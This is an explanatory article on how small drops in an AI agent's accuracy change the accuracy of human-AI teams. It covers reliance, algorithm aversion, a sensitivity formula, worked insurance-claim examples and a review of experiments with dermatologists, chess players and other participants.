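# How small declines in an AI agent's quality affect the performance of human-AI teams

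## What it means for a team to lose more than its agent lost

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that produce one result together. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a diagnostic model's opinion, or a programmer and a coding assistant edit the same files. Developers usually test the AI system by itself on a fixed set of cases and publish the share it gets right, but the organisation that deploys it needs to know how often the person and the system are right together. When the system gets slightly worse, the team's performance sometimes falls by more than the system's. In other experiments people made up for most of the decline, and in one field experiment the people with the weaker system did better than those with the stronger one.

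In a hypothetical case, an assessor at an insurance company decides whether claims are valid. Working alone, she is right on 80% of them. With an AI system that is right on 95% of the same claims, she reaches 94%. The supplier then changes the system, and its accuracy falls five points to 90%. The pair's accuracy falls six points to 88%.

An *agent* is an AI system that advises a person or acts alongside one. *Agent accuracy* (a) is the share of cases the agent gets right when scored alone, which here falls from 95% to 90%. The *unaided baseline* (h) is the person's performance on the same cases without the agent, here 80%. *Joint performance* (T) is the result the two reach together, which falls from 94% to 88%. The *benefit* is joint performance minus the unaided baseline (T − h). *Sensitivity* is the drop in joint performance divided by the drop in agent accuracy, here 6/5, or 1.2. The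 team loses more than the agent when sensitivity is above 1.

### One loss in three units

Whether the assessor's loss is "disproportionate" depends on how one counts it.

| Unit | Agent alone | Person and agent together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% to 90%, 5 points lost | 94% to 88%, 6 points lost |
| Errors | 5% to 10%, doubled | 6% to 12%, doubled |
| Lead over the unaided person | 15 points to 10, down 33% | 14 points to 8, down 43% |

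The team's accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points than its agent's. Over 1,000 claims, the agent alone makes 50 more mistakes than before, and the team makes 60 more. An assessor who let 50 new agent errors through would add only 50 mistakes to the team's total. So either she also changed how she used the advice, perhaps by rejecting some that was right, or the agent now makes its errors on different claims, failing on some she cannot check and succeeding on others she would have got right anyway.

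The change sounds much worse when measured in errors, because the pair's mistakes doubled. The agent's mistakes also doubled, so by this measure the team lost exactly in proportion to its agent, and the doubling alone does not show that the team is fragile. Errors are still the natural unit for whoever handles the consequences, since a department that hears appeals against wrong decisions may have twice the work.

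The loss is even larger as a share of the benefit the company bought the agent for. The agent used to add 14 correct decisions per 100 claims and now adds 8, a 43% fall. This measure is useful for budgeting, but it becomes erratic when the benefit is small. If the pair had started at 82% and slipped to 81%, that one point would have been half the benefit. A percentage fall is meaningless if the benefit was zero to begin with, and sometimes there is almost none. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists who performed, on average, about the same with a diagnostic tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them.

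A claim that a team is "highly sensitive" to its agent therefore has no clear meaning without a unit of measurement. Depending on the unit, the team's six-point loss is 20% larger than the agent's loss, exactly proportional to it, or nearly half of everything the agent contributed.

### A poor team and a sensitive team

Sensitivity is the slope of joint performance against the agent's performance. It is easy to confuse with the level of joint performance, which most headlines about human-AI teams concern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that the combination did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reserves the word "synergy" for teams that beat the better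 of the two, which is a demanding standard. The insurance pair shows no synergy, since it scores 94% against the agent's 95% and later 88% against 90%, but it beats the unaided assessor by a wide margin both times.

A team can also do badly without being sensitive to its agent's decline. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time alone and consults an aid that is right 70% of the time. She accepts its advice in half of the cases. In the other half she solves the problem herself, but is right only 40% of the time because she has used up time on the advice. Overall she is right 55% of the time (half of 70% plus half of 40%), which is worse than she does without the aid. If the aid's accuracy then dropped by five points and she still accepted half of its advice, her accuracy would fall by two and a half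 points. That is half of the aid's loss, so her sensitivity is 0.5.

### Reliance

The agent's quality affects the team's through *reliance*, the extent to which a person's final decision follows the agent. Researchers distinguish reliance from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an experimenter can observe; a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. *Overreliance* means following the agent's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects these terms to misuse and disuse, the names Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures in their 1997 work on automation.

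If an assessor already thinks a claim is valid and the agent agrees, her decision doesn't show whether she relied on the agent, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. They then count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. This makes the measured versions of the terms narrower than the everyday ones. For example, a person who was already wrong, and whom a wrong agent confirmed, does not count as overreliant.

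The two rates also have different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams of people answered questions with AI help, reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. Comparing these percentages doesn't show which failure leads to more wrong answers, because that depends on how often each opportunity arises. If an agent is right on 90% of claims, the assessor receives right advice on 90 claims in every 100 and wrong advice on 10. If she rejects the right advice on 5% of the 90, and so decides wrongly, she gets four and a half claims wrong. She would have to follow the wrong advice on 45% of the 10 to get as many wrong.

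### Agents that advise and agents that act

The assessor's agent advises her on one claim, she accepts or rejects the advice, and somebody can later mark her decision right or wrong. Other agents act in a shared task. They write part of the document, steer part of the vehicle, or change files that the person will work on next. The person may have no separate recommendation to reject, and a mistake can change the situation that both of them face afterwards. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces a related division to the 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a tool that extends a person's abilities.

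Accuracy is often the wrong measure for an agent that acts. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 participants to human-human or human-AI teams that made advertisements for a think tank. The human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker and better text, while the human-human teams produced better images. If the agent's writing had been slightly worse, the effect could have looked mild when measured by the number of ads and serious when measured by the quality of the text.

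When people and an agent act together, it is also harder to tell whether the agent caused a change in the team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people worked with a teammate they believed was an AI but that a human expert secretly controlled. These teams did worse than teams that knew they were all human, and the gap was widest on hard tasks. Believing the teammate was a machine was apparently enough to disrupt coordination, so a drop in team performance after an agent changes does not by itself prove that the agent got worse.

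### Amplified, damped and reversed losses

Two groups of researchers have studied these questions, largely with different equipment. The older group has worked since the 1980s on imperfect automation such as alarms and warning displays. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) summarizes its finding that people with a highly reliable aid do better than they would alone but worse than if they had simply obeyed it. As the aid's reliability falls, people depend on it less, though they may keep depending on it after it has become worse than no aid. This literature puts that crossover at around 70% to 75% reliability, a figure that does not transfer easily to other tasks. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, ran a meta-analysis of this research to look for a standard for judging a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft.

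The newer group studies advice from machine-learning systems and, lately, chatbots. This literature grew quickly after about 2018, the year Raees and Papangelis chose as the start of their search. Most of the 22 experiments they kept date from 2023 to 2025. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

Damped losses, in which a team loses less than its agent lost, are well documented. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Alone, the models were 25 points apart in accuracy. With users, the gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users of the strong model lost some of its accuracy by asking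 ambiguous questions. Users also sometimes caught mistakes, and the weak model made more of them. If the weaker model is treated as a degraded version of the stronger, the sensitivity is between 0.2 and 0.36. That is a generous assumption, since the models were different products and no participant experienced a decline.

The sensitivity also depends on which cases are included. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ChatBench answers from people who had tried each question first, keeping only the cases in which the model had committed to a definite option. In these cases, GPT-4o scored 88.4% alone and 85.1% with a user, while Llama scored 78.7% alone and 79.5% with a user. The gap between the models was therefore 9.7 points alone and 5.6 points with a user, a sensitivity of 0.58. This is almost three times the value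 for people who answered first in the full set.

A smaller study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), found no loss in joint performance. It compared agents that were right 66% and 55% of the time, both with confidence ratings that separated their right answers from their wrong ones almost perfectly. People ended at 78% accuracy with either agent. But those with the weaker agent had started four points higher, so they gained 21 points from its advice, while those with the stronger agent gained 25. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, this small difference in benefit may be due to chance.

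Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a reversed effect among 181 professional recruiters hired to judge job applications. Some had an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all of them knew which they had. Those with the weaker algorithm spent longer on each application and judged more accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiter's confidence in each decision, but not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. The result is therefore only suggestive for a company that cares just about who gets an interview.

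These studies show how a team can lose more than its agent lost, but they do not measure how much more. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people trusted an AI system and it did worse than they would have done, their trust and performance both fell on the next case. One agent error can therefore hurt the team on two cases. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used a tool less after it made more errors. The average bid for the tool, the study's measure of use, was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Using the agent less dampens the team's loss if people reject the wrong advice, but amplifies it if they reject right and wrong advice alike, because they then add their own mistakes to the agent's.

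### The decisions at stake

The insurance company may have to decide whether to deploy its agent, restrict it to some claims, update it, or withdraw it. No single number is enough for all four decisions. Deployment depends on the benefit and the cost. Kong and colleagues add an option that companies tend to leave out, in which the company lets the agent decide alone where it reliably beats the team and withholds its advice where the person does better without it. In the example, the agent is more accurate than the pair before and after the change, so the company needs a reason other than accuracy, such as legal responsibility, to keep the assessor in the process.

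Whether to accept an update depends on sensitivity, or how much the team's accuracy falls for a given fall in the agent's. If the supplier's new version is cheaper, the company should weigh the saving against the team's six extra errors per 100 claims, not the five in the supplier's test report. Whether to restrict the agent's use depends on where the new errors occur, which the company can't tell from either accuracy figure.

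The word "disproportionate" is most likely to mislead when a company is deciding whether to withdraw the agent. The pair lost more than its agent lost, but at 88% it is still eight points better than the assessor alone. Going back to the old version would recover six points, while removing the agent would lose eight more. That estimate assumes that the assessor can still reach 80% on her own. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that long use of AI can erode the skills people need to work without it, so a company that measured its staff's unaided performance before deployment may find that they do worse when it takes the agent away.

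## Calculating the team's loss when people use advice as before

The insurance company can estimate how much a worse agent would lower the team's accuracy before it accepts one, as long as the assessor keeps using advice as she does now. It needs the agent's accuracy, a, and two figures about the assessor. r₊ is the share of her final decisions that are right when the agent was right, and r₋ is the share that are right when the agent was wrong.

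### The formula for joint accuracy

The agent gets a share a of the claims right and the remaining share, 1 − a, wrong. The assessor decides rightly on r₊ of the first group and on r₋ of the second. Adding the two gives the team's accuracy:

T = a·r₊ + (1 − a)·r₋

The formula follows from the definitions alone. Neither it nor the results derived from it below come from a published study. The formula holds for any set of past decisions that someone can mark right or wrong. It works as a forecast only if r₊ and r₋ stay the same when the agent's accuracy changes.

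If the assessor uses advice as before, joint accuracy changes linearly with agent accuracy, and the slope, r₊ − r₋, is the team's sensitivity. When the agent starts to get a claim wrong that it used to get right, the assessor's chance of judging that claim correctly drops from r₊ to r₋. If she always copies the agent, r₊ is 1 and r₋ is 0, so the slope is 1 and the team's accuracy falls by as much as the agent's. If she ignores the agent, the slope is 0, provided that the claims the agent gets right and those it gets wrong are equally hard.

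The slope cannot exceed 1 because r₊ and r₋ are both shares between 0 and 1. A team that uses advice as before therefore cannot lose more points than its agent's gross loss, which counts the cases the agent newly gets wrong without subtracting those it newly gets right.

### A ten-point fall, worked through

Suppose an assessor judges 80% of claims correctly on her own, 95% when the agent's advice is right, and 45% when it is wrong. Right advice then raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 35.

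With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.90. If the agent's accuracy falls to 80%, the team's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85. The team loses five points when the agent loses ten, so the sensitivity is 0.5. The team's advantage over the unaided assessor halves, from ten points to five.

| Agent accuracy | Joint accuracy | Points above the unaided person | Points above the agent alone |
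|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 15 | −5 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 75% | −5 | 15 |

The values in the last column improve as the agent gets worse. With the 80% agent, the pair shows synergy, leading by five points, while with the 90% agent it only equals the agent. A company that chose the agent with more synergy would make 50 more wrong decisions in every 1,000.

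### Break-even accuracy

In the table the agent stops being useful at 70%. To find this point for any team, set joint accuracy equal to the unaided baseline, h, and solve for a:

a* = (h − r₋) / (r₊ − r₋)

For the assessor, this is (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.70. The numerator is what she loses from wrong advice, and the denominator is that loss plus what she gains from right advice. The formula applies only if r₊ is larger than r₋, which it will be unless advice pushes people away from the answer it recommends or the agent's mistakes fall on unusually easy cases.

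An agent can be less accurate than the person and still help her. This assessor is right 80% of the time alone, but she would benefit from an agent that is right 75% of the time because she rejects a good part of its wrong advice. A person can also do worse with an agent that is more accurate than she is. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* describes a hypothetical decision maker who accepts half of the aid's advice and is right 40% of the time on the other half. If that 40% holds whether the aid is right or wrong, her r₊ is 0.70 and her r₋ is 0.20. With an unaided baseline of 60%, the aid's break-even accuracy is 0.80, so an aid that is right 70% of the time would still lower her accuracy.

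In the formula, break-even accuracy depends on how well people perform alone and on how they respond to right and wrong advice. These factors vary with the task and the people, so the crossover of 70% to 75% from automation research does not transfer easily.

Break-even accuracy also determines what share of the benefit a decline removes. The benefit equals (r₊ − r₋) × (a − a*), so when the agent's accuracy falls by d points, the team loses a fraction d / (a − a*) of its benefit. In the example, the agent started 20 points above break-even and lost ten, so the team lost half its benefit. A five-point fall would remove a quarter of the benefit if the agent started at 90%, and all of it if the agent started at 75%. This fraction doesn't depend on the slope, so a team with a low sensitivity can still lose its whole benefit to a small decline if its agent started barely above break-even.

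### What the rates were among dermatologists

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) gives counts detailed enough to fill in the formula. In the summer of 2023, the researchers showed 24 images of skin lesions to each of 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average. The dermatologists marked on a sliding scale whether each lesion was benign or malignant, saw a simulated AI system's rating, and could then move their mark. The researchers made the system wrong on five images and told participants it was 80% accurate overall. Marks near the middle of the scale counted as wrong.

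Dermatologists were right in 64% of cases before the system's advice and 65% after it. When the system was right, their final answers were right in 2,986 of 4,237 cases, so r₊ was 0.70. When it was wrong, their final answers were right in 490 of 1,115 cases, so r₋ was 0.44. These figures give a slope of 0.27 and a break-even accuracy of 0.75. The system's accuracy was 0.79, so a five-point fall would apparently have eliminated its benefit.

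That forecast is too pessimistic, because the five images on which the system was wrong were harder than the rest. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right on 67% of the images where the system would be right and on 51% of those where it would be wrong. Küper and colleagues picked the five images at random and list uneven difficulty among the study's limitations. The advice raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by 7.1 points where it was wrong, so more than half of the gap between r₊ and r₋ existed before the advice appeared.

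A company that records people's first answers can work with these two changes directly. If G is the gain from right advice and L is the loss from wrong advice, then:

- the benefit is a·G − (1 − a)·L
- the slope is G + L
- the break-even accuracy is L / (G + L)

In the worked example, G is 0.15 and L is 0.35, which gives the same answers as before because that example treats all claims as equally hard. For the dermatologists, the slope falls from 0.27 to 0.10 and break-even accuracy from 0.75 to 0.69. If the system's new errors mislead dermatologists about as often as its old ones did, a five-point decline in the system's accuracy would lower joint accuracy by half a point, which is half of the system's original one-point benefit.

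Correcting for people's initial accuracy can matter even more. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from several experiments, including one in which 258 people planned trips with AI advice. On the cases where the advice was wrong, participants' average accuracy was 47% before the advice and 46% after it, so the final figure alone would make the harm look much greater than it was. Final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the experiment's six conditions, but most of that variation was already present in the first answers.

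The dermatologists' sensitivity is low because they gained little from the system's advice, so they had little to lose if it got worse. The advice was right in 1,384 cases where their first answer was wrong, and they corrected only 139 of them, or 10%. Where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they gave up 82 of 569 right answers, or 14%. If they had always followed the system, they would have been right 79% of the time on these images.

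Their break-even accuracy is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the few cases where the system was wrong. Liu's reanalysis gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 9.0 points for the loss from wrong advice. If the gain from right advice is held at 3.1 points, break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.74. This range accounts only for differences among the dermatologists. All 1,115 decisions made after wrong advice concern the same five images, and five other lesions might have given a different result. Any company with an accurate agent will have this problem, because the agent will make few mistakes from which to estimate r₋.

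### Art novices lost more to wrong advice

Liu applied the same measure to an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which 244 people without special expertise assigned images to art periods. They too saw 24 images and received wrong advice on five. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51.2% before the advice to 34.0% after it. This 17.2-point loss is more than twice the dermatologists', although the tasks differed as well as the people.

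The novices also made more use of right advice, so they did not necessarily need a better agent than the dermatologists did. When the agent was right, the novices corrected 31% of their mistakes on average, compared with 10% for the dermatologists. Liu gives no accuracy for the 19 images with right advice, so estimating the gain from that advice requires an assumption. If the novices working alone would have been right on half of those images, correcting 31% of the other half would add about 15 points. Their slope would then be about 0.33, three times the dermatologists', but their break-even accuracy would be only about 0.53. On this rough estimate, an agent that was right 60% of the time would help the novices and slightly harm the dermatologists, even though the novices are more sensitive to the agent's accuracy.

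### Experiments that changed the agent's accuracy

The calculations so far predict what would happen if an agent got worse. Three experiments varied the agent's accuracy and measured the team's accuracy at each level.

| Experiment | Agent accuracy | Joint accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, first five decisions after the fall | 80% to 20% | 69.6% to 20.8% | 0.81 |
| Chess, next five decisions | 80% to 20% | 69.6% to 32.8% | 0.61 |
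| Military command task | 100% to 80% | 93.8% to 88.8% | 0.25 |
| Sorting shapes, hard cases | 82% to 50% | about 2 points lower | 0.06 |

The chess data come from Chong and colleagues, who had 100 people make 30 decisions each with an AI adviser. For part of the group, the adviser's quality collapsed after the twentieth decision. Liu reanalysed the data and found no comparable change in the players' own first choices, so the loss came from the advice rather than from harder positions. The first five decisions after the collapse are probably the closest the data come to testing what happens when people use advice as before, since the players had had little time to notice the change. If they treated the advice exactly as before, solving the formula backwards from the two accuracies implies that they were right on about 86% of decisions when the adviser was right and on only 5% when it was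 wrong, which is close to copying it. Over the next five decisions they recovered about a quarter of the loss.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012), an older study of automation, found a much flatter slope. It mainly tested whether a gene predicts how easily computer advice misleads people, using two groups of 50 participants selected by genotype. In a simulated command task, each participant had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Averaged over both groups, participants were right on 83.2% of trials alone, 93.8% with an aid that was always right, and 88.8% with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

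With the always-right aid, r₊ was 0.94. If r₊ was the same with the imperfect aid, r₋ was about 0.69 and break-even accuracy about 0.58. Participants could click a button to see the distances behind each recommendation, which may be why they caught so many bad ones. But everyone worked alone first, then with the always-right aid, and last with the imperfect one. If people improved with practice, the imperfect aid looks better than it was, and both the slope and the break-even accuracy should be higher.

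The third experiment lets us compare the formula's forecast with a measured result. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with one aid that was right 82% of the time and another that was right 50%. On hard shapes, averaged over both aids, the students were eight points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. That gap gives a slope of 0.08, so a 32-point fall in the agent's accuracy should lower the team's accuracy by about 2.6 points. The measured loss was about two points. On easy shapes the gap was four points, so the predicted loss was 1.3 points, but the students did about equally well with either aid.

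The forecast for the hard shapes was nearly right even though the students used the two aids differently. They were clearly less accurate when the better aid gave wrong advice than when it gave right advice, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference with the worse aid. Students could readily learn which aid deserved attention, since each had its own avatar and session, and they received feedback after every trial. The low slope is also partly due to the choice of participants. The researchers excluded four of the original 36 because they were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the better aid gave wrong advice. These may have been the people who relied on the aid most.

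All these sensitivities are below 1, but the agents' quality fell by 20 to 60 points, far more than a supplier's routine update would be likely to lower it. If people respond differently to small declines than to large ones, the sensitivity to a five-point decline could be higher or lower than any of these.

### How a team can lose more than its agent

The insurance pair's six-point loss could fit within this limit if its agent now errs on different claims, because the agent's gross loss would then be more than the five points in the supplier's figures. The limit applies only to the accuracy of single decisions, not to outcomes such as hours spent on repairs or the success of a task with many steps.

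The remaining possibility is that the assessor changes how she uses the advice, so that r₊ and r₋ move as the agent's accuracy moves. The slope then has two more terms:

dT/da = (r₊ − r₋) + a·r₊′ + (1 − a)·r₋′

Here r₊′ and r₋′ are the rates at which r₊ and r₋ change as the agent's accuracy rises. If the assessor responds to a worse agent by rejecting more of its right advice, r₊ falls as a falls, so r₊′ is positive and the slope is steeper. If she also catches more of its mistakes, r₋ rises as a falls, so r₋′ is negative and the slope is flatter.

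Suppose that when the agent in the worked example falls from 90% to 80% accuracy, the assessor becomes warier and r₊ drops from 0.95 to 0.88, while r₋ stays at 0.45. The team's accuracy is now 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.794, a loss of 10.6 points compared with the agent's 10. Five of those points come from the agent's new errors, and the other 5.6 come from the right advice she now rejects. Her break-even accuracy has also risen from 0.70 to 0.81, so an 80% accurate agent that would clearly have helped her under her old habits now leaves her slightly worse off than she would be alone.

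Being warier of advice helps the team only if she catches enough more mistakes. When the agent is 80% accurate, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so she must gain four points of accuracy on wrong advice (r₋) for each point she loses on right advice (r₊). To offset the seven-point drop in r₊, she would have to raise r₋ from 45% to 73%. With a 90%-accurate agent, she would have to gain nine points for each point lost.

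The art experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can become warier of wrong advice without also becoming warier of right advice. Liu found that participants whose final answers were more accurate on the five images with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was weaker among the dermatologists, who may have been better at telling good advice from bad. But both results compare different people using the same agent, and one person whose agent gets worse may respond differently.

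## Finding out how people will respond to a worse agent

When an agent gets worse, the assessor may stop consulting it, carry on as before, or check its advice more carefully. Suppose again that she is right on 80% of claims when she works alone. When she uses the agent, she is right on 95% of the claims it gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong. The table shows how each response affects the team when the agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

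| Response | Joint accuracy before | Joint accuracy after | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops consulting the agent | 90% | 80% | 2 |
| Carries on as before | 90% | 87.5% | 0.5 |
| Catches enough extra mistakes to absorb the loss | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If she stops consulting the agent, the team's accuracy falls by ten points, even though the worse agent would still have raised her accuracy by 7.5 points. To keep the team's accuracy from falling at all, she would have to correctly judge 62% of the claims the agent gets wrong, up from 45%, without rejecting any more of its right advice. That would probably take her more time, which accuracy doesn't measure.

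Abandonment is the only one of these responses that can make the team's performance fall by more than the agent's, and even partial abandonment can do this. If the assessor stopped consulting the agent on a third of her claims, chosen without regard to whether the agent was right, the team would lose exactly five points, the same as the agent. If she stopped consulting it on more than a third, sensitivity would be above 1.

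If people abandon the agent completely, the team loses its whole benefit, however small the decline that caused it. The sensitivity is therefore the benefit divided by the decline, so if a one-point decline made the assessor abandon the agent, the sensitivity would be 10. Teams that gain little from their agent can lose little by abandoning it. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study gained one point from their system. If they had abandoned it after a five-point decline, their sensitivity would have been only 0.2.

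### Abandoning an agent after seeing it make mistakes

*Algorithm aversion* is psychologists' term for people's reluctance to use a statistical forecast even when it is better than a human one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, participants predicted how well business students had done from their application data. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

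Some participants first watched the model make 10 or 15 predictions and learned the true answers, while others did not see it perform. All then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen a person's predictions, although 83% of the participants who saw both had seen the model do better. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

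The size of the effect varied greatly. In the first student study, the reported test statistic implies that seeing both sets of predictions cut the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points. In the larger airline study, among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The insurance team's sensitivity would be 1.1 if a decline drove away an extra 40% of the company's assessors, and 0.62 if it drove away an extra 8%.

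These figures probably overstate the effect of a small decline, because Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model's errors with people who had not. Nobody in their studies saw a model get worse. An agent that is right 90% of the time also makes mistakes, and some people will abandon it because of them. Suppose each assessor learns the outcome of 20 claims and abandons the agent if it got three or more wrong. About 32% of assessors would abandon the 90% agent, and about 60% the 85% agent. Average joint accuracy would be 86.8% with the better agent and 83.0% with the worse one. The sensitivity would be about 0.75, which is higher than if everyone had carried on as before, but below 1.

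One possible reason for the aversion is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Participants in the larger airline study who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen the model's predictions still expected about 15. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) reviews research suggesting that, when expectations are high, trust falls more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's. But unmet expectations of perfection can't be the whole explanation, because participants generally thought the model more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction, and many still chose the person.

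People can also withdraw cooperation without rejecting any advice. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people move boxes with a virtual robot in a computer game. For half of them, the robot failed at its job in the second game. Some boxes took both players to move, so participants could choose how much to help. Those whose robot failed trusted and liked it less. They also became less trustworthy teammates, by a measure that included their willingness to help.

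### Evidence that people do not always overreact

In the three student studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, participants had to commit to one source for all ten of their paid predictions. The assessor, however, can accept the agent's advice on one claim and reject it on the next, which may make her less likely to stop using the agent altogether. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

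Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They separate earlier research on matters of taste, in which people relied more on friends than on algorithms to recommend books and jokes, from experiments in which people had seen an algorithm make a mistake. An assessor might therefore be willing to follow an agent until she sees it fail.

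A recent experiment with generative AI suggests that people may react too little to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Judged by its success rate, the tool was worth 45 cents with one error in ten and 25 cents with five, but the average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21.

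Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. But that doubt would not fully explain why their bids changed so little. If they expected to succeed only 60% as often as the tool had in the demonstration, they should have bid 27 cents after one error and 15 cents after five. By the simple calculation, they bid too little for the better tool and did not lower their bids enough for the worse one.

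The researchers also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. A mistake that looks foolish to people will not necessarily make them abandon the agent. However, participants didn't see the results of their own attempts until the end of the study, so the experiment can't show how they would react to a failure on their own work.

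### Rejecting right advice while still using the agent

An assessor who still reads the agent's advice may follow it less often, including when it is right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their 193 participants chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 simulated missions, and on each mission a decision aid recommended one of two vehicles. The aid was right on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others. Participants learned after every mission whether it had been right.

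People with the less reliable aid rejected more of its right advice. This lowers r₊ in the slope formula, so the team's loss is larger than the formula predicts for people who use advice as before. The extra rejections occurred only when the display gave a limited explanation of the aid's reasoning. They disappeared when the display also showed which hazards the aid had considered and how those hazards had changed its scores. Participants could then judge the advice on each mission instead of relying on the aid's record.

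The results do not give r₊ exactly. Gegoff and colleagues counted participants as correct only if they also recognised whether the aid's information was accurate, and they classed the aid as unreliable whenever its information was wrong, even if it recommended the right vehicle. The two groups also had different aids from the start, so no participant saw an aid get worse.

People may underuse even a good aid that has not changed. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people make yes-or-no judgments with and without an aid, which gave its own judgment and an estimate of its certainty. They used d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well the aid could tell signals from noise. A d′ of zero means pure guessing, and better detectors have higher values. Their aid had a d′ of 3, which means it is right on about 93% of trials if signals are present half the time and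 it has no bias towards either answer.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the teams with several mathematical models of combining two sources of information, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. The teams performed almost as poorly as the least efficient models predicted, while pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently. For example, an assessor might be right 80% of the time and an independent aid 93% of the time. If the assessor combined her evidence perfectly with the aid's, the pair would be right about 96% of the time. If they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would be right about 87% of the time, worse than the aid alone.

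This kind of underuse lowers the team's accuracy without making the team more sensitive to a decline in the agent, since the pair that tosses a coin loses only half a point for each point the aid loses. Underuse makes a decline more harmful only if people underuse the agent more as it gets worse, which these benchmarks did not test. A company that finds its staff ignoring good advice therefore has a reason to improve how they use the agent, but no evidence yet that a small decline would be unusually harmful.

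### Carrying on as before

In the chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, which Liu reanalysed, players kept following an adviser whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 20%. Over the next five decisions, the players' own accuracy fell by 49 percentage points to 20.8%, compared with the adviser's 60-point drop. The players' accuracy partly recovered over the last five decisions.

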